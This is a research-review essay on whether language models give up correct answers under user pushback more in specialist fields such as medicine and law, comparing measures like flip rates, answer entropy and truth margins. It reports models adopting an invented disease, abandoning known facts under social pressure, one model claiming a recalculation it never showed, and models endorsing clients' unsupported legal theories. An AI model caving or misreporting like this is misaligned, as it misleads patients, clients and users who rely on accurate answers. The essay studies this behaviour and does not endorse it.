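# Do language models cave more to users in specialist fields because they know less there?

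## The claim and the measurements needed to test it

Large language models often give up an answer when a user disagrees with it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Google's Gemma-3-27B read a patient's account of symptoms, adapted from a US medical licensing question, and put the correct diagnosis at the top of a ranked list. The patient, played by a second language model, then claimed to have Vorliera syndrome, a disease invented for the experiment, but reported no new symptom or test result. One turn later, Gemma ranked Vorliera syndrome first. In conversations of this kind, Gemma ended up with the invented disease as its leading diagnosis half the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

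Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, though they disagree about how broadly the term applies. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about whether softening the tone or withholding criticism counts. For disputes about facts, sycophancy can be defined simply as moving towards a user's stated view whether or not there is good reason to. Caving, a more neutral term, means giving up one's answer after a user disagrees or proposes another, and it leaves open whether doing so was reasonable.

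Language models may cave to users because they lack knowledge. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen when a model is given a rare clinical case that its training text did not cover. The model has no firm view, so it adopts the diagnosis the user suggests. If this is typical, it matters for testing models as well as for medicine. The full claim has three links.

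1. Models cave more on questions they know less well.
2. Specialist domains, meaning fields such as medicine or law whose questions normally require professional training, contain more of those questions.
3. General benchmarks, the standard question sets on which researchers compare models, contain fewer of them, so their scores understate how sycophantic models are in specialist fields.

Each step in the claim could be false independently of the others. A model might cave just as readily on facts it never gets wrong as on other facts. Training on a large amount of medical text might make it more confident about pharmacology than about some everyday subject. And if a general benchmark contains many obscure questions, or uses harsher pushback than a real patient would, it could overstate how often models cave.

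The Vorliera case does not fit the claim neatly, because Gemma had the right diagnosis. Gemma may still have been unsure of it, and the exchange alone does not show how confident it was. Testing the claim requires counting how often the model changes its answers and separately measuring how confident it was beforehand.

### Counting changed answers

Most studies of caving use the same four steps. The user asks a question, the model answers, the user disputes that answer or proposes a different one, and the model answers again. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer after this pushback.

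Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, applied the protocol to 500 health questions from US National Institutes of Health websites. Five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) answered first, and the researchers kept only the trials with a correct first answer. The user then asserted a false claim that a physician had checked beforehand. One of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each reply, including its own, held to the correct answer or moved to the false claim. Across all conditions, including some where the prompt supplied the verified answer, 6.99% of replies moved to the false claim. All of these were harmful flips, changes from a right answer to a wrong one, because the design allowed no other kind.

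Other studies measure different things under similar names. Guo and colleagues ask a model to choose among four options, then present a fifth, which is always wrong, and ask it to stay or switch. They count every switch, so the total includes changes from one wrong answer to another as well as changes from right to wrong. Manoranjan and colleagues count any change in the leading diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 42.7% of their conversations, and in nearly half of those the model moved to a third diagnosis that the patient had not proposed. The choice of measure can make a large difference even for a single model. When the patient's claim was a close alternative to the truth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%.

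The flip rate can also include corrective flips, which are changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Two models could each get 80 of 100 questions right and then change 20 answers under pushback, giving both a flip rate of 20%. If the first model corrects 15 wrong answers and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, it ends with 90 right. If all 20 of the second model's changes are from right to wrong, it ends with 60 right.

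Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a contrast of this sort between two Anthropic models on arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters over several rounds. When a fairly confident user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones, usually after redoing the calculation. Its replies contained visible numerical work 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time under most of the civil pushbacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one transcript it announces a recalculation, shows none, and gives a new wrong value.

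Some answers would also have changed without pushback. Huang and Zhang count these with a matched control, which replays the same conversation without the pushback, and subtract that number before attributing any changes to the user. The correction can be large. Manoranjan and colleagues included a patient who accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions. By the third turn, GPT-5.6 Luna had still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had given its highest confidence rating, and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, had dropped 56.5%.

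### Reading how sure a model is

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Manoranjan and colleagues did so on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 regardless of their internal certainty. Ratings this closely bunched separate firm answers from shaky ones only crudely. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that GPT-4 still switched answers at 98.9% stated confidence. We can't tell from that figure alone whether stated confidence is a poor measure of real confidence or real confidence does little to keep a model from switching.

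Token probabilities show how strongly a language model favours an answer without relying on the model's description of itself. The model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. These probabilities also reflect things unrelated to knowledge, such as the length of the prompt and the syntax of the answer, as Guo and colleagues point out. A model that is equally likely to write "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" will look undecided, although both names mean the same disease. Access to the probabilities is also limited. Manoranjan and colleagues used them for six of their nine models, and all six were open-weight.

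A third approach is to ask the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. Guo and colleagues take 100 samples per question from their open-weight models, and 50 from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to save money. They summarise the spread as an entropy, here called answer entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a and the sum runs over all the answers. The unit is the bit. If all 100 samples agree, p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so the entropy is 0. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A split of 50 to 50 gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is exactly 1 bit. Samples spread evenly over ten options would give 3.32.

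A question counts as certain for that model if its entropy is zero and uncertain if its entropy is above zero. This cutoff is coarse, because a question on which 99 samples agree and one differs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits but is grouped with questions on which the samples split evenly between two answers.

Agreement among samples also has two weaknesses. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it 100 times out of 100, so zero entropy shows that the model's answer is consistent, not that it is correct. A finite number of samples can also miss an answer the model gives less often. Huang and Zhang, who draw 21 answers for each moral question in their study, note that 21 agreeing draws are compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer on each draw. By the same calculation, 50 agreeing draws are compatible with a chance of about 6%, and 100 with about 3%.

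### Thin margins and strong pushes

De Marez and colleagues use a measure that takes the truth into account. They give a model a question with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and compute the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. This difference, before any pressure, is the truth margin. It is positive when the model favours the right answer and grows as that preference strengthens. They then add pressure, such as a user who is sure of the wrong answer, and compute the difference again. The model's pressure sensitivity is how far a given pushback moves the margin towards the wrong answer, and the size of that movement is the push.

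A flip is then a threshold event. It happens when the push exceeds the truth margin, and not otherwise.

If the margin is 2 in natural logarithms, the right answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one, so with only two options the model gives it a probability of 88%. A push of 1 reduces the margin to 1 and that probability to 73%, but the model still prefers the right answer, so this doesn't count as a flip. A push of 3 would instead reduce the margin from 2 to −1, making the wrong answer more probable, and this would count as one flip.

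On a second question, the model starts with a margin of only 0.5 in favor of the correct answer, so a mild push of 1 flips it. The flip rate counts this case the same as the one with a margin of 2 and a push of 3, although the causes differ. Better knowledge would have helped on the second question, where the margin was thin, whereas on the first a strong push overrode a reasonable margin. For ignorance to explain why models cave more in specialist fields, most flips there must come from thin margins, and the flip rate alone can't show whether they do.

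Entropy recovers some of the missing information, but it can't reliably distinguish between large margins. Two questions with margins of 6 and 12 will both usually produce 100 identical answers, because even at a margin of 6 the wrong answer has a probability of only about a quarter of one percent. Both questions therefore count as certain, even though a push of 8 would flip the first answer and not the second. So when a model caves on certain questions, sensitivity to pressure is the natural explanation, but differences in how well it knew the answers may still play a part.

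Margins are also hard to compare across models, because a model that assigns more extreme probabilities will tend to show both larger margins and larger pushes. De Marez and colleagues found that margins in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, spread 3.9 times as widely as in the corresponding base models. They therefore also report pushes divided by the spread of each model's margins. Whether an answer flips still depends on the raw pushes and margins, but the rescaled pushes are the better guide to whether one model is more easily swayed than another.

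### Not knowing, and questions with no clear answer

Answers can also spread because the question is ambiguous. A description of a rash and a fever may fit two diseases equally well, and a model with a perfect grasp of dermatology ought to divide its answers between them. The ignorance explanation is about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model knows or can do. More training data could shrink that kind. It would do nothing for the rash. (The technical name for uncertainty that lies in the question is aleatoric.)

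Repeated sampling picks up both kinds of uncertainty but can't separate them. Guo and colleagues treat their entropy as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is valid only to the extent that each question has one defensible answer. Specialist questions may fit that assumption less well than most. Manoranjan and colleagues drew cases from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and from DiagnosisArena, a harder set built from clinical case reports. In 26.4% of the DiagnosisArena cases, against 12.5% in MedQA, a wrong option was almost indistinguishable from the right answer by a measure of similarity between disease names. A model's answers might vary more on DiagnosisArena partly because the options overlap, and someone looking only at the entropy would attribute all of that variation to ignorance.

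The mix of questions in a test set also affects the overall caving score, which Huang and Zhang write as an average of the rates in each band of certainty, weighted by each band's share of the questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model caves on 10% of certain questions and 40% of uncertain ones. Its overall rate would be 13% on a general benchmark with 10% uncertain questions and 22% on a medical one with 40% uncertain questions. In this case, the three-link claim is true. But the medical rate would also be 22% if only 10% of the medical questions were uncertain and the model caved on 20% of the certain ones because users in the medical test posed as physicians. Telling these cases apart requires the caving rate and the number of questions in each band, for both fields, under the same pushback.

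### Three positions

Social psychology has an older version of the dispute. In a 1955 study of how groups sway individual judgement, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative influence, where a person yields to keep the peace, from informational influence, where a person yields because the other may know better. Guo and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They compare caving when a model is certain to normative influence, and caving that increases with uncertainty to informational influence. The comparison is between patterns of behaviour and does not require that a model want harmony or trust anyone.

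One view is that models cave mainly where their knowledge is weak, which fits the finding that they change their answers more often when they are less certain. The main rival view is that sensitivity to pressure matters more than ignorance, because training on human preferences rewards agreement even on facts the model knows well. The other rival view is that unsure models do yield more, but that this is often reasonable because a shaky opinion should shift when somebody disagrees with it.

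That last position needs a standard for when a model has shifted too far. Ye and colleagues describe one from Katherine Atwell and colleagues, which counts as sycophantic only the part of a shift that exceeds what a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. A model evenly split between two diseases could meet that standard if it leaned towards the one a physician favours. Gemma's move to Vorliera syndrome is much harder to defend, because the patient had offered no evidence beyond the claim itself.

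## The view that models cave where their knowledge is weak

If weak knowledge makes models cave, a model should give up its answers more often on questions it is less sure about. Guo and colleagues designed an experiment to look for that pattern. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed caving to training that rewards a model for pleasing people. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if this training were the only cause, a model would give up confident answers as readily as uncertain ones, so a caving rate that rises with uncertainty would need a further cause.

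### Caving rises with uncertainty

The method, MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation), uses ten-option multiple-choice questions from two hard benchmarks. MedXpertQA supplies 921 questions on diagnosis and 631 on treatment, and MMLU-Pro supplies 844 on economics and 789 on business. Six open-weight models answer every question, and GPT-5.4 answers 300 from each set. Each question's answer entropy is calculated from repeated answers to the full ten-option version, before any pushback.

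For the pushback test, Guo and colleagues cut each question to four options: the right answer and three random wrong ones. They then suggest a fifth option, which is also a random wrong answer. The pushback in the main runs is very gentle. In the second message, the user only asks the model to consider the new option, without arguing for it or saying that the model's first answer was wrong.

The table shows the percentage of answers each model abandoned, first on certain questions and then on uncertain ones.

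| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 37.1 → 50.5 | 32.2 → 43.1 | 13.5 → 40.9 | 22.8 → 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 → 53.2 | 26.2 → 32.0 | 11.8 → 29.1 | 14.1 → 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 → 25.4 | 23.2 → 32.5 | 7.4 → 21.4 | 7.4 → 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 → 67.2 | 45.0 → 56.4 | 20.0 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 5.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 4.6 |
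| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 → 48.2 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 10.0 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 |
| Average | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.5 → 35.1 | 10.1 → 37.6 | 16.2 → 29.9 |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, the model abandoned uncertain answers more often than certain ones. The average gap was 10.6 percentage points on both medical sets, 13.7 on business and 27.5 on economics. This two-group comparison doesn't show the full increase, because the uncertain group mixes mild doubt with near-guessing. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted curves to the full range of entropy. On economics, the fitted rate of abandoning answers rises from about 10% for Llama and 25% for Qwen at zero entropy to nearly 100% for both as entropy approaches 2 bits, the entropy of an even split among four answers.

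The most dramatic figure in the table, Llama's jump from 7.0% to 77.2% on economics, is based on few questions. Llama abandoned 9.9% of its economics answers overall, which implies that only about 4% of the questions, or roughly 35 out of 844, were uncertain. Without Llama, the average gap on economics falls from 27.5 points to about 20, which is still the largest of the four.

A few models abandoned their answers about as often when they were certain as when they were uncertain. Granite abandoned 25.2% of its certain diagnoses and 25.4% of its uncertain ones, and Olmo's rate barely changed on treatment or business questions. GPT-5.4's rate rose by only about 1.5 points on diagnosis, but its overall rate implies that it was uncertain on only about 100 of those questions, so the true gap could be several points.

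Olmo fits this view worst. It was often unsure, on up to three-quarters of the questions in a set, yet it had the lowest overall switch rate of the seven models on three of the four subjects. Gemma was certain about most questions but still changed 39.9% of its certain diagnoses. So uncertainty helps predict which answers a given model will change, but it poorly predicts which model will change the most answers.

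### A better suggestion, or a more expert user

Guo and colleagues then varied how plausible the suggestion was. For each question, they ranked the nine wrong options by how often the model had chosen them in its repeated answers. In one version, the model first chose among the right answer and the wrong options ranked second to fourth, and the second message suggested the top-ranked wrong option. Another version did the same with options from the bottom of the ranking. Models switched more often to the plausible suggestions, on both certain and uncertain questions. This is roughly what the ignorance view predicts, because a model that finds a wrong option plausible should prefer its original answer only slightly.

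However, part of the effect comes from the design. If a model's top choice among the ten options is wrong, it is also the top-ranked wrong option, so the plausible version withholds it in the first turn and suggests it in the second. A model that switches is then returning to the answer it gave before any suggestion. The main runs have a milder form of this problem, because a wrong top choice has a one-in-nine chance of being the random suggestion. Guo and colleagues count every switch, so their rates include these returns.

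They also varied who made the suggestion. In place of the neutral wording, the user either claimed to believe the new option was correct, or reported that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched more as the claimed expertise rose, but how this interacted with uncertainty depended on the model. On the economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched about as often as before when it was certain of its answer, but its switch rate rose more steeply with uncertainty. That fits the ignorance view well, since an expert's opinion should count for more when a model has little knowledge to weigh against it. For Mistral and Qwen, the economists' suggestion instead raised the switch rate on questions the model had answered the same way 100 times, and the rate rose no more steeply with uncertainty than before. Olmo switched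 more on the questions it was certain about, and its switch rate also rose more steeply with uncertainty.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A model that isn't sure of its answer may change it when someone merely asks again. If a model gives two answers equally often, two independent attempts will disagree half the time. More generally, the chance that two independent answers differ is

1 − Σ p(a)²

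where p(a) is again the share of samples that gave answer a. For a split of 90 to 10 this comes to 18%, and for unanimous samples it is zero. A caving rate could therefore rise with uncertainty even if the user had no influence at all.

In MUSE's second turn, the model has to choose between two options, and a model with only a weak preference between them will sometimes pick the new one no matter where it came from. MUSE cannot rule this out, because it has no version of that turn without the user's suggestion. Huang and Zhang compare fourteen earlier instruments for measuring sycophancy with their own, and they list MUSE among those with no matched control.

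Huang and Zhang's own method, SycoLens, measures how certain a model is. It includes 240 short first-person accounts from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, and the model judges whether each narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang treat the model as certain about an account if all 21 of its initial verdicts agree. If at least four of the 21 differ from the majority, they place the account near the model's decision boundary, where it would split evenly between the two verdicts.

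They then show the model one of its own earlier answers and ask for a final verdict. In one version the user first claims to be fairly confident that the opposite verdict is right, and in another the user says only that the answer doesn't seem right. They measure the effect of the user's line as the share of answers that change minus the share that change in the matched control. For example, one account describes someone pouring water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 attempts and again in the control, but switched to "wrong" after the user's confident opinion.

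Across ten models, the confident opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger near the boundary than on accounts the model was certain about (95% interval 34.8 to 44.8). For the mild dispute, the difference was 36.5 points (32.1 to 41.0). Ordinary re-asking can't explain these differences, because the control already removed the answers that would have changed without the user. Sonnet 5 had one of the largest increases. The confident opinion moved it by 17.5 points on accounts it was certain about and by 91.7 points near its boundary, though only ten accounts were near the boundary.

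Re-asking also changes a model's answers less often than the formula suggests, because the earlier answer is still in the conversation. Huang and Zhang took answers that a model had given in only a minority of its attempts and replayed them without pushback. Independent attempts would have reversed about 79% of these answers, but with the earlier answer visible, nine models reversed only about 33% on average. MUSE also shows the model its first answer, so the independent-draw formula probably overstates how much of the climb in MUSE comes from re-asking.

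Evidence from factual questions is similar. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 200 trivia questions and then sent various follow-up messages. Judging by the reported accuracies, the model got 119 right at first. It lost 5 of those when the user asked it to answer again but to change its answer only if sure it was wrong, and 12 when the user asked it more tersely to answer again. It lost 71 when the user said the answer was wrong without offering another, and 77 when the user stated a plausible wrong answer.

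Tran had the model always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, so re-asking was bound to change few answers. Tran also does not report whether the 77 lost answers were the ones the model had been least sure of. The experiment shows that pushback can change far more answers than re-asking on questions of fact, but not that the extra caving happens on the facts the model knows least well.

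In the moral experiment, Claude Opus 5 did not move at any level of uncertainty. It was the only one of the ten models whose movement did not clearly increase closer to its boundary. An eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, was added to the study later and was almost as steady. It abandoned its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays across all the pushback lines and answer formats. Being unsure therefore doesn't by itself make a model cave. A thin margin matters only if the user's message pushes the model, and the messages hardly pushed these two.

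### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

The moral accounts are weak evidence for this view for a different reason. They don't test knowledge, since ETHICS labels each account with the verdict most people gave, and Huang and Zhang do not treat those labels as the truth. A model whose answers split 11 to 10 over whether a narrator behaved badly may fully understand the situation, so its uncertainty need not come from a lack of knowledge.

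Huang and Zhang find that the uncertainty depends on the model as well as the account, and they call it ambiguity for a given model. The models mostly agree about which way each account leans, but the accounts near one model's boundary overlap only weakly with those near another's. However, people who know the same facts can also be torn over different cases, so this finding doesn't show that the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

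Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems do have right answers and could have provided the missing test. But they chose to set many of the problems at the point where each model's answers began to vary, so each model had at most four problems on which all its first answers agreed. That was too few for them to estimate whether models caved more when they were less certain.

Together, MUSE and the moral experiment make it likely that caving rises with uncertainty on factual questions. MUSE uses questions with right answers but lacks the matched control that the moral experiment has, and the moral experiment's questions have no right answers. This is still an inference across two quite different tasks, since models choose between two medical or economic answers in MUSE and have to stand by a moral verdict in the moral experiment.

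Tran's trivia questions allow a rougher test, which treats a wrong first answer as a sign of weak knowledge. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to cave less often when it knew the answer. It got 81 of the 200 questions wrong, and when the user said it was mistaken and supplied the right answer, it corrected 65 of them (80%). When the user objected to its 119 right answers with the same set of phrasings and supplied wrong ones, it gave up only 30 (25%).

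But the difference nearly disappeared when the user stated an answer without saying that the model was wrong. The model then corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers, or 70%, and gave up 77 of its 119 right ones, or 65%. Even the larger gap, when the user did say the model was wrong, is hard to attribute to knowledge alone, because a right answer may be more convincing than a wrong one whatever the model believed beforehand.

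### Other ways of measuring confidence

The idea that models are easier to influence where their knowledge is weak is older than MUSE. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) tested it on the open-weight models Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon. They used eight sets of questions, ranging from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. A second model recommended one of the answer options, sometimes with a short explanation, and the tested model then answered. They measured the tested model's confidence by the probability it gave each option without a recommendation.

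All three models readily followed recommendations, but did so less when they were highly confident in their own answer. Mixtral also followed wrong advice less often on the question sets where it scored well unaided. The researchers concluded that "sycophancy is largely a function of unbiased accuracy", the score a model gets without outside advice.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Much of the evidence compares whole question sets, which differ in length and format as well as difficulty, so it cannot show that the least certain answers within a set were the ones that changed. The tested model also received the recommendation before it answered, so it had no stated answer to abandon and no user to please.

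A side experiment by Anagnostidis and Bulian provides evidence against this view. When the largest Llama 2 model gave the advice, the 7-billion-parameter version followed it 71% of the time and the 70-billion version 93% of the time. Larger models usually know more, so if models caved because they knew less, the larger one should have followed the advice less often. Anagnostidis and Bulian had expected it to follow the advice more often, and suspected that training models to be helpful had made the larger ones more sycophantic.

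In a newer study, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tried to separate how hard a question is from how sure the model is. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing other participants give plainly wrong answers. They showed models images and asked, for instance, which of two colours matched a third. The prompt listed wrong answers from up to ten supposed participants. The researchers made the task harder by making the two colours more similar, and they measured conformity as the probability the model then gave to the wrong answer.

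Difficulty strongly predicted conformity. For one Qwen model, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that every harder set of images produced more conformity. In an analysis of all the models together, a model's own confidence had no significant effect on conformity once difficulty was taken into account (p = 0.46). Some models conformed less when they were more confident, and others conformed more.

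This result may not count against the view that difficulty matters because it makes a model unsure. Bellina and colleagues measured confidence by the logit of the correct answer, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. With two options, the probability depends on the difference between their logits. Scores of 10 and 9 give the first option the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, although its logit is five times as large. So a high logit doesn't necessarily mean the model is confident, and it could fail to predict conformity even if the truth margin, which takes the difference, did predict it.

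The near-perfect link between difficulty and conformity should also be given less weight. Bellina and colleagues count the whole probability of a wrong answer as conformity, not just the increase that other participants cause. A model that struggles to tell two similar colours apart will make more mistakes even on its own, and those mistakes raise its conformity score. This is the same problem as with re-asking, and here it would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

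Tran's experiment shows that the choice of confidence measure can matter a great deal. Tran recorded four kinds of confidence for the same answers. Three were the confidence the model stated in words, the probability it assigned to the wording of its own answer, and P(True), the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The fourth came from a probe, a simple statistical classifier that Tran had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity.

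Before any pushback, the last three measures ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, scoring near 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.56, barely better than chance. A researcher who sorted this model's answers by stated confidence might find no link with caving simply because stated confidence is such a poor measure of what the model knows.

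The four measures also moved in different directions after the user's next message. When the user just asked again, stated confidence fell, the probability of the wording and the probe's reading both rose, and P(True) hardly changed. When the user argued for a wrong answer, P(True) dropped steeply, most of all on the questions where the model caved. Any test of whether low confidence leads to caving therefore has to measure confidence before the user objects, because a later measurement partly reflects the effect of the objection.

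Tran had planned one such test before generating any data. It compared how well the probe and stated confidence predicted which answers would survive misleading pushback. The probe did slightly better, by 0.06, but the uncertainty range included zero, so the test was inconclusive.

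## The view that sensitivity to pressure matters more than ignorance

A model may know an answer well and still give it up because its training has taught it to defer to users. On this view, pressure from a user is often enough to make a model abandon answers it holds firmly as well as those it holds weakly, so teaching it more medicine or law would do little to stop it caving in those fields. The view depends on two claims, that models abandon answers they know and that it makes little difference how firmly they held them. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. The evidence on the second is mixed, and the results seem to depend on what the user says and how developers trained the model.

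### Training that rewards agreement

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree with users.

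Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in human preference data from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which reply people had preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

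Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether people preferred a reply, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies that scored highly on the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

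Training can amplify a bias of this kind. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on a covariance, calculated over the replies the model would have given before this training. The covariance is between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward. Since a reply either endorses the belief or doesn't, it can be written as

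p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where p is the share of replies that endorse the belief, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the other replies. The first two factors are never negative. So training makes endorsement more common if endorsing replies earn more on average, and less common if they earn less.

The preference for validating replies seems to vary. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines it in three sets of preference data, including Anthropic's. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree also depended on the subject of the conversation. If that is right, models could learn to defer more in one field than in another even if they knew both equally well.

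### Giving up answers the model had right

Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After each answer, the user said they didn't think it was right and asked if the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes also replaced right answers with wrong ones, even when they had stated high confidence in the right ones.

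However, Tran's experiment showed that stated confidence is weak evidence that a model knew the answer. Sharma and colleagues checked knowledge more directly in another test. They chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake. One could identify John Donne as the poet who wrote "Song", but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her. This is sycophancy about a known fact, but it isn't caving, because the assistant had not yet given its own answer.

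De Marez and colleagues checked knowledge on a much larger scale, with 56 open-weight models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept a question only if the model favoured the right answer over a plausible wrong one and produced the right answer in at least one of 20 free attempts. That minimum is low, but the median for retained questions was 19 successes.

They then added 13 kinds of social framing to the questions. Eight of these supported the wrong answer. The table shows how often each of the eight made the models switch to that answer, averaged over the 56 models.

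| Framing | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert supports the wrong answer | 55% |
| A random person supports it | 46% |
| The user supports it, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
| A majority supports it | 21% |
| Five controls that support no answer | under 1% each |

De Marez and colleagues measured the truth margins before adding any framing, so the margins were the same in every row. The difference between 17% for a very unsure user and 55% for an expert can therefore only come from the strength of the pressure. This is strong evidence that pressure matters a lot, even on facts the models usually get right. However, the averages include very small models and models without instruction tuning, so they are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would switch.

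Part of the push may also have nothing to do with deference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 13 versions of models from five open families. One prompt merely mentioned an option, with a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B." This alone produced between half and all of the push that a professor's endorsement did. De Marez and colleagues' controls do not single out any answer, so they can't show how much of the push in their experiment came from naming one.

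### Specialist questions

There is less evidence from specialist fields. In Ping and colleagues' study of health questions, models sometimes changed correct answers, although their confidence in some of those answers may have been low.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as lawyers, using 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. Legal experts rewrote each case as two lists of facts, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. On average, about 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. Each model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo, which a panel of other language models scored against both lists.

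The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but treated only 58% of them correctly in its memo, and it resolved 54% of the legal issues. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, covered 77% of the facts and resolved 33% of the issues. Zhang and colleagues report that models may turn a client's unverified account into legal analysis that favours the client, a behaviour they call legal sycophancy. In their illustration, the model accepts the client's theory that something is legally invalid, asks questions that invite the client to confirm it, and then puts the unsupported conclusion in its memo.

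If the models knew the relevant law, this behaviour would be good evidence that they use their knowledge to serve the client. But a model could also score this low because it didn't know the law well enough to challenge the client, or because it failed to ask the right questions. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, came last of the 26 and resolved only 5% of the issues. Attributing the low scores to deference would require knowing how the models analyse the same cases when they start from the court's facts instead of the client's story.

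### Firmer answers without more knowledge

If training makes models deferential, then models that have been through more of it should be easier to push. De Marez and colleagues tested this by comparing instruction-tuned models with their base models, the versions that have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The margin that remains under pressure is the truth margin minus the push, so the difference between the two versions splits into two parts:

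M₂ − M₁ = (T₂ − T₁) − (P₂ − P₁)

M is the margin under pressure, T is the truth margin and P is the push, with 1 for the base model and 2 for the tuned model. Tuning can protect an answer by raising T or lowering P.

In the median comparison, tuning widened the truth margin by 10.75 in natural logarithms, so the right answer's advantage in probability grew more than 40,000-fold. The push also grew, by 2.67, but mostly because tuned models assign more extreme probabilities. Relative to the spread of each model's margins, tuned models were about as easy to push as base models, but their margins were still clearly wider. On the same questions and pressures, the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3% with tuning.

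This seems to support the ignorance view. Tuning protected the models mainly by making them favour the right answer more strongly, with no clear sign that it made them more deferential overall. Yao and colleagues found something similar when the user's opinion came before the question. The opinion shifted the models' preferences by roughly similar amounts for firm and loose answers, so whether an answer flipped depended mostly on how large its lead was beforehand.

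But a wider margin doesn't have to come from more knowledge. In Yao and colleagues' models, tuning widened the favoured answer's lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose by up to 17 points. The tuned models also became firmer about their wrong answers. So the evidence from tuning shows that margins protect answers, but it doesn't show that learning more about a subject widens them.

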